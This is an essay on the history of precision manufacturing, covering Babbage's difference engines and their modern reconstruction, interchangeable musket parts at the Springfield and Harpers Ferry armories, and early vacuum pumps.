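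Rubbing two surfaces together can produce an accurate mirror because spherical surfaces stay in contact as they slide in every direction. A telescope mirror should be a paraboloid, but one of Herschel's size differs from a sphere by less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and a little extra polishing can make up the difference. Rubbing cannot produce a gear, a stepped shaft or the long V-shaped guides of a lathe, because those shapes do not stay in contact in this way. Opticians could therefore reach very high accuracy without helping anyone build a better lathe.

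Norio Taniguchi, the Japanese engineer who coined the word "nanotechnology", charted how machining became more accurate over the twentieth century, with separate curves for ordinary, precision and ultra-precision work. He projected that the finest work would be accurate to about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, by 2000. The curves record what people achieved with the money, customers and knowledge they had, so they cannot show whether each level of accuracy had to come before the next, or how quickly someone who already knew the later methods could have reached it.

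The history of screw-cutting lathes suggests that a lack of demand, as well as of knowledge and tools, held back accurate machines. Grace's Guide's *Early Lathes* describes one that Andrey Nartov built in Russia in 1718, with gears linking the work to a lead screw. In 1741, more than fifty years before Maudslay's lathe, the clockmaker Henry Hindley showed John Smeaton, who later designed the Carron boring mill, a lathe that could cut screws of any fineness from a single master screw. Grace's Guide attributes the slow spread of such machines partly to limited demand, since a manufacturer would pay for one only if it worked more cheaply or more accurately than a skilled turner. Cantrell and Cookson make a similar case about metal frames. Workmen would have had to chip, file and scrape the first large iron lathe by hand, and although that lathe would have made later machines much cheaper, few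 people could justify the expense without being sure of buyers.

Somebody in 1720 who knew all these methods could probably have skipped the century of ground plates and hand-filed screws that came before the first good lathe. Three-plate scraping needs cast iron, a hard steel scraper and some pigment, all of which were available. A nineteenth-century manual reprinted in Chest of Books' *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* explains how to prepare the castings with a chisel and file, so the method does not require a planing machine.

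A lathe needs straight guides before it can cut an accurate screw, and the maker has to check those guides against a flat plate or straight edge that somebody has already scraped. A measuring machine then needs both the flat surfaces and the screw. Every stage takes skilled labour, even after the first good machine has been built. Halsey explains that makers scraped the guides of each new planing machine against a straight edge, because planing them on an older machine would have made the errors grow again.

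## Making thousands of similar parts and Babbage's engines

Maudslay and Whitworth learned to make a single screw or plate very accurately, but Charles Babbage, a London mathematician, needed thousands of small parts that closely matched one another. He wanted a machine that would calculate and print the mathematical tables used by navigators, astronomers and insurers, which people still worked out by hand. In 1821 he and the astronomer John Herschel compared two sets of calculations for the same tables and found so many disagreements that Babbage wished steam could do the work.

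Babbage designed several such machines but never completed one. Histories of computing usually say the workshops of his day could not make parts precisely enough, but Doron Swade argues in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that no evidence from the period supports this. Swade, who was a curator at the Science Museum in London, led a project to build one of the machines to test the claim.

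### Calculating with nothing but addition

Babbage called his machine a difference engine because it used the method of finite differences, which replaces multiplication with repeated addition. Collier (1970), in *The Little Engines that Could've*, gives one of Babbage's favourite examples, the expression x² + x + 41:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
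| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 10 | 2 |

The first difference is how much the value has grown since the row above. The second difference is how much the first difference has grown, and it is always 2. To find the value at x = 6, a clerk needs only two additions, 10 + 2 = 12 and 71 + 12 = 83.

The same shortcut works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of x with fixed multipliers. If the highest power is n, the nth difference is constant. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate either of them closely over a short range. An operator could therefore tabulate them in stretches, resetting the machine for each one.

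A difference engine holds each number in a column of toothed wheels, one wheel per digit, and adds each column to its neighbour. In 1822 Babbage finished a small working model that produced thirty values of the expression above in two and a half minutes. Because the machine calculates each value from the one before, a single wrong digit could spoil the rest of the table. Babbage boasted that his engines would jam rather than give a wrong answer.

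### Carrying tens without jamming

The hard part of mechanical addition is carrying. Adding 1 to 9,999,999 changes every digit, and in earlier calculators the last wheel had to push all the others around at once. Swade (1999) explains in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, a talk at Stanford University, that this limited those calculators to six or eight digits, or perhaps twelve.

Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849, has eight columns of 31 wheels. It carries digits in a separate step after each addition. During the addition, any wheel that passes from 9 to 0 knocks a small bronze lever from one notch into another. Steel arms arranged in a spiral then sweep past the levers, starting with the lowest digit. If a lever is in the second notch, the arm catches it and moves the next wheel on by one. If that wheel stood at 9, it goes to 0 and sets its own lever before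 the next arm arrives. The arms move only one wheel at a time, so the force needed stays small however many digits there are. But a lever that moves slightly too far or too little will miss its notch.

Babbage also added locks, which are blades that slide between a wheel's teeth while the wheel should be still. If the wheel is slightly out of place, the blade pushes it back into position. Each wheel has the digits 0 to 9 four times around its edge, so one digit takes up 9 degrees. When a wheel is out by more than a quarter of a digit, or 2¼ degrees, the blade hits a tooth and the engine jams.

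Because of the locks, small errors do not build up from turn to turn, but every wheel has to be within its limits on every turn. If each of n wheels fits well enough with probability p, and the wheels are independent, then

chance that they all fit = pⁿ.

If each wheel has a 99% chance of fitting correctly, a machine with 20 wheels has an 82% chance of working when first assembled. For Difference Engine No. 2, which has 248 wheels, the chance is 8%. Workmanship that is good enough for a small calculator can therefore be far too poor for a large one, unless somebody finds and corrects the bad fits.

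### The end of Difference Engine No. 1

Babbage's earlier design, Difference Engine No. 1, was much more complicated. It needed about 25,000 parts and would have stood eight feet high. The government granted him £1,500 in 1823, and he hired Joseph Clement, a toolmaker who had worked for both Bramah and Maudslay. Collier found no written record of what the Chancellor of the Exchequer had promised Babbage, and it was unclear from the Treasury's letter whether the £1,500 was meant to pay for the whole machine. The project had no budget, no delivery date and no payments tied to progress.

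By late 1827 Babbage had spent or owed about £3,500. Herschel, who looked after the work while Babbage travelled in Europe, complained in April 1828 that Clement had drawn £550 in a few months and had very little to show for it. Babbage replied that Clement was probably cutting little metal for the engine and spending much of his time on tools. He suspected Clement meant to charge him for these tools and then keep them.

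In 1832 Clement assembled about 2,000 parts into a small section of the engine, which still works. The following year he and Babbage quarrelled over payment for moving the workshop to a fireproof building beside Babbage's house. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that Clement stopped work and dismissed his men. He had made about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts, most of which were later scrapped. The bill came to £17,470, at a time when a new steam locomotive cost £784. After the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, called the engine "worthless", the government formally abandoned the project in 1842.

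Clement was legally entitled to keep the tools and drawings, and he did, so Babbage lost much of what the money had bought when they quarrelled. IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Clement*, which reprints work by the historian Michael Williams, quotes an 1863 letter in which Babbage described how much toolmaking the engine had required. He had needed "an identity amongst hundreds and even thousands of similar parts". Existing methods were slow and required the very best workmen, so he and Clement planned several new machine tools. One had two slides set at right angles on a lathe, so they could use circular cutters, drills and saws anywhere on a flat surface. Clement's equipment grew from one small lathe in his front kitchen to a large building full of tools.

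The letter is some evidence for the view that Swade rejects. Babbage found that the methods of 1823 could not produce thousands of matching parts, though he did not complain that nobody could cut a single part finely enough. But he was writing forty years later, and probably gave himself too much credit for the improvement. Clement had built lathes with slide rests in Aberdeen before 1813, and Williams describes him as a respected engineer before he met Babbage. A lathe that Clement made for Babbage in 1823–24 survives, with a slide rest far too big for its bed. Science Museum Group's *Lathe with slide rest and appliances* suggests that he may have put it together from whatever he had to hand. The government's money certainly paid for better tools and for the training of men such as Whitworth, who worked for Clement until the project ended, but nobody can tell how much of this Clement would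 have achieved with other customers.

### Building the engine in 1991

The Science Museum began its project to build a Babbage engine in 1985. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the aim was to find out whether Babbage could have built his engine and whether it would have worked. The Science Museum chose Difference Engine No. 2 because its drawings were complete and it needed only a third as many parts as the earlier design.

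The drawings gave the shape and approximate size of each part but no materials, tolerances or methods of manufacture. To find out what precision Babbage could have obtained, Allan Bromley of the University of Sydney and Michael Wright of the Science Museum measured parts that Clement had made for the first engine. Copies of the same part agreed to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 millimetres). The museum therefore decided to make no part more precisely than workshops of Babbage's time could (Swade, 1996, *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2*).

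The museum did not otherwise try to copy Clement's methods. It used computer-controlled machines to make the repeated parts, and it welded pieces that Babbage would have forged. It chose a bronze to match the composition of his metal, but one part used a grade of steel he could not have bought. Swade maintains that this part affected only how fast the engine could run.

The engineers also had to correct Babbage's design. The wheels as drawn turned the wrong way for the carry levers to work, so Bromley mirrored some of the parts. Babbage had also provided no way to hold the starting numbers in place, so friction dragged some wheels out of position while the operator set up a calculation. The museum added locks that slid into place by hand, and a gear that made the handle four times easier to turn but the engine four times slower. The team used only devices available to Babbage, and he would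 probably have found the same faults once he started building. Still, the museum tested a corrected version of his design, and the people who corrected it already knew a great deal about machinery.

In 1989 the museum built a small trial piece that successfully added two-digit numbers. The full calculating section, finished in May 1991, kept jamming. *Build*, the chapter on assembly in Swade's technical account, describes one cause that the trial piece had not revealed. The arms that turned the wheels caught on them while descending, especially on wheels set at 0 or 9, where there was little clearance. The engineers fixed this by bevelling the undersides of the arms. Finding such faults was slow because Babbage had provided no way to disconnect one part of the machine from another. When it jammed, the engineers felt for loose parts with a screwdriver and worked back to the one that had stuck.

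On 29 November 1991 the engine completed its first full calculation, the first hundred values in a table of seventh powers. The calculating section had cost just under £300,000. The museum finished the printer in 2002, which brought the total to about 8,000 parts.

The museum's engineers had expected the copies of each part from computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable, but they were not. Fitters had to adjust parts to within a few thousandths of an inch, above all in the carry mechanism. They checked that each of the four projections on a wheel moved its lever by exactly one notch, and bent the lever with a special tool if it did not. With 210 levers, that meant about 840 checks. Swade takes this as proof that Babbage was right to insist on high precision. It also suggests that Clement's precision was not quite enough on its own, since the museum had deliberately worked no more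 finely than he did. But Clement's men were skilled fitters, and a single engine did not need interchangeable parts.

The reconstruction is therefore good evidence that Babbage's contemporaries could have reached the necessary precision, with final fitting by hand. However, the measurements come only from parts that survived, so we don't know how many others Clement spoiled or threw away. On the other hand, machine tools had improved by the time Babbage designed the second engine, more than a decade after Clement stopped work.

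### What twelve thousand parts cost

The museum ordered 4,000 parts from 46 firms and had them in six months, while Clement's one workshop took about ten years to make some 12,000. The museum therefore did not test whether a Victorian workshop could have made thousands of such parts at an affordable price. Babbage could not easily have divided the work among many firms, because workshops had no common standards. Even two lathes in the same shop might cut different screw threads, so a bolt from one would not fit a nut from the other.

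The accounts of the first engine allow a rough estimate:

£17,470 ÷ 12,000 parts ≈ £1.46 a part.

Clement had earned three guineas (£3.15) a week as a highly skilled mechanic in Aberdeen, so the average part cost nearly half a week of such a mechanic's pay. At this rate, all 25,000 parts would have cost about £36,400.

That is too pessimistic, because the £17,470 also paid for tools and drawings, which Clement would not have needed to make again. If these took a share t of the money, the remaining 13,000 parts would have cost

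13,000 × £1.46 × (1 − t).

This comes to about £18,900 if t is zero and about £9,500 if t is a half. Nobody knows the true share, though Babbage's letter of 1828 suggests it was large in the early years. Assembly and hand fitting would have added to the cost. The lower figure also depends on Clement's tools still being available, which they were not after the quarrel.

Babbage had inherited about £100,000 in 1827, and Swade thinks he could have paid for his engines himself. But in 1834 he thought of the Analytical Engine, a far more ambitious machine that an operator could program with punched cards, and he spent most of his remaining working life on it.

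Babbage's later work suggests that he could have built an engine for less money. While designing the Analytical Engine he learned to simplify his mechanisms, and he then designed Difference Engine No. 2, which handles ten more digits than the first engine. It has 8,000 parts, including the printer, fewer than the 12,000 Clement had already made for the first engine by 1833. If Babbage had thought of the simpler design in 1823, the same workshop and money might have been enough to finish it. The comparison is rough, because the printer has fewer repeated parts than the calculating section, and unusual parts cost more to make. But the simplification required no new tool or material, so a better designer could plausibly have removed most of the difficulty. Babbage offered the new design to the government in 1852, but it showed no interest.

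### The Scheutz engines

Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer and journalist, read about Babbage's first engine in 1834 and decided to build one. He began with models of wood, pasteboard and wire. His son Edvard, still a teenager, took over the work in 1837, and in 1843 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences certified that their machine worked. Swade says it had a wooden frame and was made with simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. The article *P. G. Scheutz, Publicist, Author, Scientific Mechanician, and Edvard Scheutz, Engineer* calls it a model in metal, so the working parts were presumably metal and the frame wood.

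The Scheutzes succeeded with poor tools partly because they attempted much less than Babbage. In 1840 their machine handled five-figure numbers and one order of difference, and by 1842 they had extended it to three orders. If every column held five figures, the extended machine had about 20 number wheels, compared with 248 in Difference Engine No. 2. A builder can correct 20 wheels by trial and error much more easily than 248. The Scheutzes later wrote that if they had attempted more they, "from mere want of means, would probably have produced no working machine at all".

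The Scheutzes also left out Babbage's locks. They used a government grant to have a larger metal engine built by 1853. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought it for £1,000 and hardly used it. A London firm made another for the General Register Office, which used it for part of a set of life-expectancy tables in 1864. According to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*, this engine was temperamental because it lacked Babbage's safeguards, and it did not bring the savings the office had hoped for. Both Scheutzes died bankrupt.

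Their experience makes it hard to argue that a lack of precision prevented difference engines in general. People could build a small one with a poor lathe and a medium-sized one at a price an observatory could afford, but few buyers wanted either. Airy and leading astronomers in Sweden and France did not believe table-makers needed such machines. If Clement had finished the first engine, it would probably have worked, but it might have sat idle, like the one in Albany.

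### Simulating the Antikythera mechanism

Researchers can also test an old machine by simulating it on a computer. *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (Szigety and Arenas, 2025) simulates a bronze astronomical calculator that divers recovered from a ship wrecked in about 60 BCE. Turning one input drove a long train of gears, which moved pointers for the sun, the moon, the calendar and coming eclipses. Mike Edmunds had measured the positions of the gear teeth in X-ray scans and concluded that the calendar and eclipse pointers would have been accurate enough for their purpose, but the moon pointer would not. His model ignored the shape of the teeth, so he could not use it to predict whether they would catch.

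Szigety and Arenas gave their simulated gears triangular teeth like the originals, and found that this shape alone made little difference to the pointers. They then added two kinds of error: random misplacement of each tooth, and a regular error that came partly from mounting the gear off-centre. They ran each of 15 gear pairs 200 times. When the random error was 4% of the spacing between teeth, with no regular error, no pair jammed more than twice. When they added a regular error of half a degree, one pair jammed in 168 runs and another in 99. Large gears were affected most, because the same angular error shifted their centres further while the teeth stayed the same height.

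The researchers also simulated the whole mechanism 30 times with the errors Edmunds had measured. It jammed in 90% of the runs, typically after the sun pointer had moved through about four months. They concluded that either the mechanism never worked or its original errors were smaller than the measured ones. They think smaller original errors are more likely, since few people would build something so elaborate that did not run. Two thousand years of corrosion may have bent the gears, many of which are incomplete, and the scans may not be sharp enough to locate the tips of the teeth.

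So the simulation is better evidence about how much error the mechanism could tolerate than about whether its maker kept within that limit. Bromley and Wright could measure Clement's well-preserved parts directly, and the museum then had to get a physical machine to work. That exposed problems, such as the arms that caught on the wheels, which a simulation would have included only if somebody had thought of them. Szigety and Arenas could change one error at a time and repeat the test thousands of times, which would be impractical with a three-ton engine.

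The simulation also places errors at random and doesn't account for fitting by hand. An ancient craftsman could have turned two gears together, felt where they caught and filed those teeth until the gears ran freely, though they might still look irregular in a scan. The Science Museum's engineers needed that kind of adjustment even with computer-controlled machines, so the simulation probably overestimates how often the ancient mechanism would have jammed.

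## Interchangeable parts at the United States armories

From the late eighteenth century, government officers in France, Britain and the United States wanted musket parts so alike that a spare would fit any musket without filing, because an army's muskets broke far from any workshop. Clement's men, by contrast, were building one machine in one workshop, so they could file a part of Babbage's engine until it fitted.

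The lock was the hardest part to make this way. It struck a flint against steel to light the powder, and it had some twenty levers, plates, pivots and springs. According to the Open University's *Introducing engineering*, French locksmiths searched through piles of parts for a set that nearly fitted, then filed the parts until the lock worked. Early workmen at Springfield Armory, the government's musket factory in Massachusetts, also fitted each lock by hand. They stamped identifying marks on the parts because a part from one lock would not work in another, according to the National Park Service's *Making Guns*.

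### How errors add up across five parts

Suppose that five plates lie side by side in a slot. Each should be 10 millimetres thick, and the stack works if its total thickness is within 0.05 millimetres of 50. If each plate can be wrong by up to t, the worst case is that all five are wrong in the same direction:

worst error of the stack = 5t.

To guarantee that every possible stack works, the shop must keep t to 0.01 millimetres.

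Five plates will rarely all be at their limits in the same direction, so engineers often use a root-sum-square estimate instead. It assumes that the errors are independent, centred on zero and spread in a bell curve, with 99.7% of plates within t. Then 99.7% of stacks are within

√(t² + t² + t² + t² + t²) = √5 × t ≈ 2.24t.

The shop can now let t rise to about 0.022 millimetres, more than twice as much, if it accepts that about three stacks in a thousand will fail.

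The estimate is wrong if the plates share an error. A worker might check each plate by sliding it into a slotted gauge, but the slot wears wider with use and lets thicker plates through. If the plates average 0.01 millimetres too thick, the stacks average 0.05 millimetres too thick, and about half of them fail. Two factories with slightly different gauges have a similar problem, even if each makes its own parts consistently. But if both use the same wrong gauge, their parts will fit each other, so interchangeability depends more on agreement with a shared gauge than on true size.

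A fitter can remove the combined error by filing the fifth plate to suit the other four, but that plate is then no longer interchangeable. Designers can also reduce the build-up by having all the holes in a row positioned from one edge of the plate, so that no hole is out of place by more than t. If a worker instead positions each hole from the last, the fifth can be out by 5t.

### Matching locks made with files

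The French gunsmith Honoré Blanc had apparently made interchangeable musket locks by 1785. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, visited him and described the visit in a letter to John Jay that August. Blanc had laid out the parts of fifty locks, and Jefferson assembled several from pieces picked at random and found that they fitted perfectly. Blanc expected to sell his muskets for two livres below the usual price, but said he would need two or three years to supply them in quantity.

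Stewart Brand, in *Precision*, a history of interchangeable manufacture, explains that Blanc's workers shaped each part by hand to match a model, using jigs to guide the file and gauges to check the result. Blanc chose the fifty locks he showed, and they do not prove that he could keep up this standard over thousands. Still, Smithurst (2019), in *France, Russia and Early Interchangeability in Firearms*, suggests that Blanc's claim was true, as was a similar Russian claim from the early nineteenth century. Brand blames politics for the end of Blanc's work, because revolutionaries wrecked his workshop and a later head of the French artillery opposed interchangeability.

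Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, promoted interchangeable parts in the United States. By May 1798 he was planning a musket factory, which he set up in New Haven with a government contract. He is famously said to have assembled ten locks in front of the Secretary of War from parts chosen at random. Raber, Malone and colleagues (1989) say in their history of Springfield Armory, *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms*, that no primary source supports the story. According to an article from the University of Houston, Whitney did give a demonstration but faked it with parts he had fitted by hand beforehand. The surviving locks are better evidence than either account. The historian Robert Woodbury reported that lock parts from Whitney muskets in one collection did not interchange.

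Invention & Technology's *Robbins & Lawrence And The American System* (1991) dates the first contract for guns with interchangeable parts to 1813, when Simeon North of Connecticut agreed to make pistols for the government. North fitted every part to the same lock, which served as his gauge. No surviving record describes how well parts from different pistols fitted together. The government later cut the order from 20,000 pistols to about 1,150.

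Springfield's muskets were still far from interchangeable in 1820. Eight years later, inspectors at the Pittsburgh Arsenal examined 100 that the armory had made in 1819 and 1820. They took five locks apart and tried each kind of part in all 20 possible exchanges. The sear, the catch that holds the lock ready to fire, worked in 14 of them, and so did the mainspring. The tumbler, which turns with the hammer, worked in 10, the bridle in 6, the sear spring in 4, the hammer in 3 and the pan in none. Suppose that someone had ignored the pans and picked the other six parts at random. If each fitted or failed independently, the chance of a working lock would have been

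0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 450.

A British parliamentary report of 1817 claimed that any part of one New Land Pattern musket lock would fit another. To test this, Williams, Abbott and Harding (2021), in *A lock so tallying in all its parts*, studied 35 surviving muskets and exchanged parts among five locks, with 20 possible exchanges. They concluded that British gunmakers had matched or exceeded the interchangeability of the American armories, though the gunmakers may have been aiming at less demanding dimensions. The British had made their locks at several sites, in wartime, with gauges and hand filing. Interchangeable locks could therefore be made without machine tools, but this took a great deal of skilled labour.

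### Gauges at Springfield and Harpers Ferry

In 1815 Springfield's superintendent, Benjamin Prescott, called it "ridiculous" to ask for lock parts that would fit any other lock. He thought this would be impossible until somebody found a material for tools that did not wear. Others expected hardening to prevent interchangeability. Lock parts have to be hard to last, but the heating and quenching that harden them can change their shape, and a file barely cuts hardened steel, so the distortion is difficult to correct.

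That same year the army's Ordnance Department made uniform muskets its policy. At first it relied on pattern muskets, which were samples for workmen to copy, but a sample does not show how close a copy has to be. A visiting officer reported in 1819 that every Springfield workman already had gauges for his parts. Raber and colleagues doubt his report, because the largest and smallest tumblers from that period differed by an average of 0.03 inches in each dimension. A workman using a gauge can feel a difference of about 0.001 inches between it and the part.

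In 1821 the head of the department, George Bomford, ordered a set of inspection gauges from Roswell Lee, who now ran Springfield. A year later Lee had not finished them. The gauge maker had to file each one by hand, checking it repeatedly against a model part, and if he removed too much metal he had to start again. In 1823 the inspectors had about eleven gauges. By about 1840 they had 66, enough to check every part of the musket. The armory's total stock grew from 382 gauges in 1834 to 754 in 1842.

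Springfield did all this with almost no measuring instruments. In 1834 it owned one straight edge and no graduated rule, so workmen could not have used a drawing marked with dimensions. Most of its gauges were slots, or moulds cut to a part's outline, and the inspector judged whether the fit was good enough. Only the barrel's bore had upper and lower limits, set by two plugs that differed by 0.009 inches on an 1841 rifle.

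John Hall made faster progress at the other government armory, at Harpers Ferry in Virginia. The War Department ordered 1,000 of his breech-loading rifles in 1819 and paid him to develop machines for making them. He used three sets of 63 gauges: one for workers, one for inspectors and a master set. Whenever the workers' and inspectors' gauges gave different results, Hall's men checked both against the master set. They could therefore find and replace worn gauges before the parts' dimensions drifted, which got around Prescott's problem without requiring a material that would not wear.

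Three examiners spent three weeks at Hall's works and praised the perfect uniformity of the arms. Their report of January 1827 states that the wooden stocks interchanged, but only implies that the metal parts did. By 1834 North was making the same rifle in Connecticut, reportedly with parts that fitted Hall's. In November 1987 Robert Gordon of Yale, one of Raber's co-authors, and the Springfield curator Stuart Vogt replaced a breech block that North had made in 1832 with one made at Harpers Ferry in 1838, and it fitted. The fit is impressive, but one exchange doesn't show how many others would have worked.

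Springfield reached a practical standard of interchangeability in 1849 with its Model 1842 musket. In 1848, workmen were assembling locks from bins of parts with a little filing. A year later, they could harden the parts before assembly, and any remaining filing had to be slight. Brand describes a much larger test at Harpers Ferry after a flood in 1852, when workers took apart 9,000 muskets, cleaned them and reassembled them from mixed parts. All of them reportedly worked.

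### How much the machines did

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating, many-toothed cutter while a slide carries the work past it. A *fixture* holds each part in the same position, so the operator doesn't have to mark out every cut. By 1852 Springfield had 57 milling machines for lock parts. Gordon compared shaping a tumbler by machine and by hand, and found that milling had cut the physical effort to a tenth of that needed with files alone.

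The machines did not finish the parts, however. In 1852, 26 men ran the milling machines and 24 others filed the milled parts until they matched the gauges. Raber and colleagues used payroll records for January of selected years to work out how the armory divided its production labour:

| Year | Filing (% of labour) | Milling and slitting (% of labour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 30 | 3 |
| 1840 | 26 | 4 |
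| 1843 | 15 | 9 |
| 1850 | 29 | 7 |
| 1860 | 23 | 12 |
| 1878 | 12 | 20 |
| 1898 | 11 | 20 |

A single month may not be typical, and the low figure for 1843 comes from a time when the armory was changing models. But in 1850, just after Springfield began to harden lock parts before assembly, filing took up about the same share of labour as it had thirty years earlier. Gordon also examined a set of gauges for the 1841 rifle and found that the makers had filed every one by hand. Machines did the heavy cutting for interchangeable muskets, and skilled men filed off the last few thousandths of an inch.

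### What interchangeability cost

According to Raber and colleagues, American interchangeable arms cost no less than contractors' arms until the Civil War, although Blanc had expected his muskets to be cheaper. They also describe Springfield's methods as expensive by the standards of private industry. They did not study costs in detail, and relied partly on earlier work by the historian Felicia Deyrup. Merritt Roe Smith, who wrote a history of the Harpers Ferry armory, estimates that the government spent more than two million dollars over forty years to develop uniform standards, and argues that nobody else could have paid for it.

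Hall's examiners thought his machines, though costly to build, would make rifles cheaply in large numbers. Hall boasted that one boy with the machines could do more than ten men with files. He paid boys 35 cents a day and skilled men $1.75. But he employed as many mechanics to look after the machines as he had people running them, so he saved less on wages than the boast suggests.

Private manufacturers adopted the machines more readily than the goal of interchangeability. Samuel Colt had 400 machine tools in his revolver factory, yet the historian David Hounshell found that the parts of his revolvers "did not come close to being interchangeable", so customers needed a gunsmith to fit a new one. Wheeler & Wilson made sewing machines with interchangeable parts and outsold Singer two to one in 1860, but Singer dominated the trade from the 1870s with machines whose parts did not interchange.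 Colt and Singer could have copied the armories, which let visitors study their methods freely, but they probably judged that a little filing cost less than the extra precision.

### Why it took more than sixty years

Springfield produced hardened, interchangeable locks sixty-four years after Jefferson's visit to Blanc. The lack of a machine tool cannot explain the whole delay, since Blanc and the British gunmakers came close to interchangeability with files and gauges. Springfield did not have to wait for a new material either. However, people had to design its milling machines and fixtures, and without this equipment the armory would have needed far more skilled filers than it could find.

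Some of the delay came from not knowing what the French had already done. French inspectors had a full set of gauges for their 1777 musket, and a set survives in Paris. Springfield's musket was based on a French design, yet Lee's struggles in 1821 and 1822 suggest that he had no French gauges to copy. The Ordnance Department sent Lieutenant Daniel Tyler to France in late 1829, and by the mid-1830s Springfield had gauges much like the French ones. No document proves that Tyler brought the idea back, but if he did, an earlier trip might have saved the armory about ten years.

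Smith emphasises steady government money, while Hounshell emphasises the conviction of ordnance officers. After the War of 1812, Hounshell writes, they thought uniform parts "would be worth almost any price" because so many damaged muskets had been impossible to repair in the field. Raber and colleagues are less sure that field repair was the motive. Springfield under Lee did not try to make fully uniform lock parts in its early years, and concentrated on burst barrels and other common failures. They think the men in charge of production cared more about consistent quality than about repairs in the field.

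*The Springfield Armory's role in developing interchangeable parts* credits a fortunate combination of location, people, policy and demand, with Lee encouraging gunmakers to share what they knew. These causes are hard to separate in one successful factory, but Harpers Ferry offers a partial comparison. The same department backed it, and Hall had working machines there by 1827. Its superintendent, James Stubblefield, tried to undermine him and prompted a congressional investigation into the cost. Hall's success is strong evidence that the technical means, at least for a small run of rifles, existed more than twenty years before Springfield's muskets became interchangeable.

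Making muskets by the thousand also took skilled workers and power. When the Springfield armory expanded in 1812, the quality of its muskets fell because it could not hire enough skilled men. It expanded greatly in 1861 with little apparent loss of quality, since by then many other industries employed people with the same skills. Water power was another local limit. Raber and colleagues calculate that in 1830 the river could drive all the armory's waterwheels at once for less than a third of the year. The armory did not have steam power until about 1843.

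Making a few hundred matching locks therefore probably depended mainly on finding someone willing to pay for the filing. Money alone would not have been enough to make tens of thousands of matching muskets in 1815, because the armory also lacked gauges, machines and trained workers. A designer who already knew the later methods could have saved much of the time spent inventing gauges and fixtures, but would still have had to train the workers. *The Development, Technology and Application of Mechanised Manufacture*, a thesis on the Enfield rifle, finds that British interchangeable production from 1857 relied heavily on technology developed in the United States, which suggests how much the machines mattered at that scale.

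### Putting tolerances on the drawings

Springfield's system depended on inspectors who knew from experience how well each part had to fit. This worked while they were all in one factory, but their knowledge was hard to pass on. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, an officer complained, with only slight exaggeration, that the gauges for the army's standard rifle had no tolerances. The armory hired a gauge company, Greenfield Tap and Die, to work out the tolerances from the rifle as Springfield actually made it and write them on the drawings. Wartime production delayed the work, and Springfield introduced the new gauges only gradually after 1919.

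Two private companies, Winchester and Remington, had meanwhile been making Enfield rifles for Britain by selective assembly, in which skilled men looked through piles of parts for ones that fitted together. For the American version of 1917, the Ordnance Department insisted on standard parts. This delayed production while the army was short of rifles, but one man could then assemble more than five times as many rifles. The price per rifle fell to about $26, from either $32 or $42 at the start of the British contract, depending on the source. Much of that saving, however, came about because the British orders had already paid for most of the machinery.

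Written tolerances can also be too strict. Frederick Colvin, an engineering journalist, remembered a rifle on the wall of a Remington inspector's office. Inspectors had rejected every part of it, but it shot well. In 1932 the parts of Colt's army pistol did not fit Springfield's new gauges, because Colt had departed from the drawings. The pistols worked, so the army changed the gauges.

Springfield had the same trouble with the M1 rifle in the Second World War. In 1943 workers took ten of the rifles apart, mixed the pieces and reassembled them without filing, and all ten worked. Yet at one point more than half of some critical parts were outside the tolerances on the drawings, while 98% of finished rifles passed their final test. Tolerances set so that parts fit even in the worst case would produce this pattern, since few rifles combine several parts at their limits. For much of the war,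 the armory's inspectors decided for themselves which faults to ignore. The armory did not give inspectors an official list of acceptable faults until 1953.

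## Vacuum pumps, light bulbs and electron tubes

A musket lock works once its parts are the right size and hardness, but a light bulb or an electron tube also needs a vacuum, which only a pump can supply. Air burns the glowing carbon filament in a bulb and gets in the way of the electrons in a tube. Physicists measure low pressures in *Torr*. One Torr is the pressure that supports a column of mercury one millimetre high, and atmospheric pressure is about 760 Torr.

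The *mean free path* is the average distance a gas molecule travels between collisions with other molecules. If the molecules have diameter d, and the gas is at temperature T and pressure p, then

mean free path = kT ÷ (√2 πd²p),

where k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. At a steady temperature, halving the pressure therefore doubles the distance. In ordinary air the mean free path is about 68 nanometres, or 68 millionths of a millimetre. At a millionth of atmospheric pressure it is

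68 nanometres × 1,000,000 = 6.8 centimetres,

which is about the width of a light bulb. At still lower pressures, a molecule usually hits the glass before it meets another molecule.

### From leather valves to jets of mercury

According to Redhead's *History of Vacuum Devices*, Robert Boyle was the first to measure the pressure a pump could reach. He reached about 6 Torr with a piston pump that Robert Hooke built in 1658–59. As the piston of such a pump rises, air from the vessel spreads into the barrel. A valve then closes off the vessel, and the piston pushes the air out of the barrel.

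The piston always leaves a little air in the space below it at the end of its stroke. If that space has volume s and the whole barrel has volume B, the leftover air expands on the next stroke until its pressure is about

760 × s ÷ B Torr.

The pump cannot lower the vessel's pressure below this limit. With s at one four-hundredth of B, the limit is 1.9 Torr, which happens to be the pressure Francis Hawksbee's pump reached in 1704. Leaks also limited the vacuum, and Chemistry World's *A deep dive into vacuum technology* attributes them to the leather valves. The pump that won first prize at London's Great Exhibition in 1851 reached 0.5 Torr. Builders had lowered the pressure only about twelvefold in almost two centuries, but Redhead points out that the experiments of the time did not require a much better vacuum.

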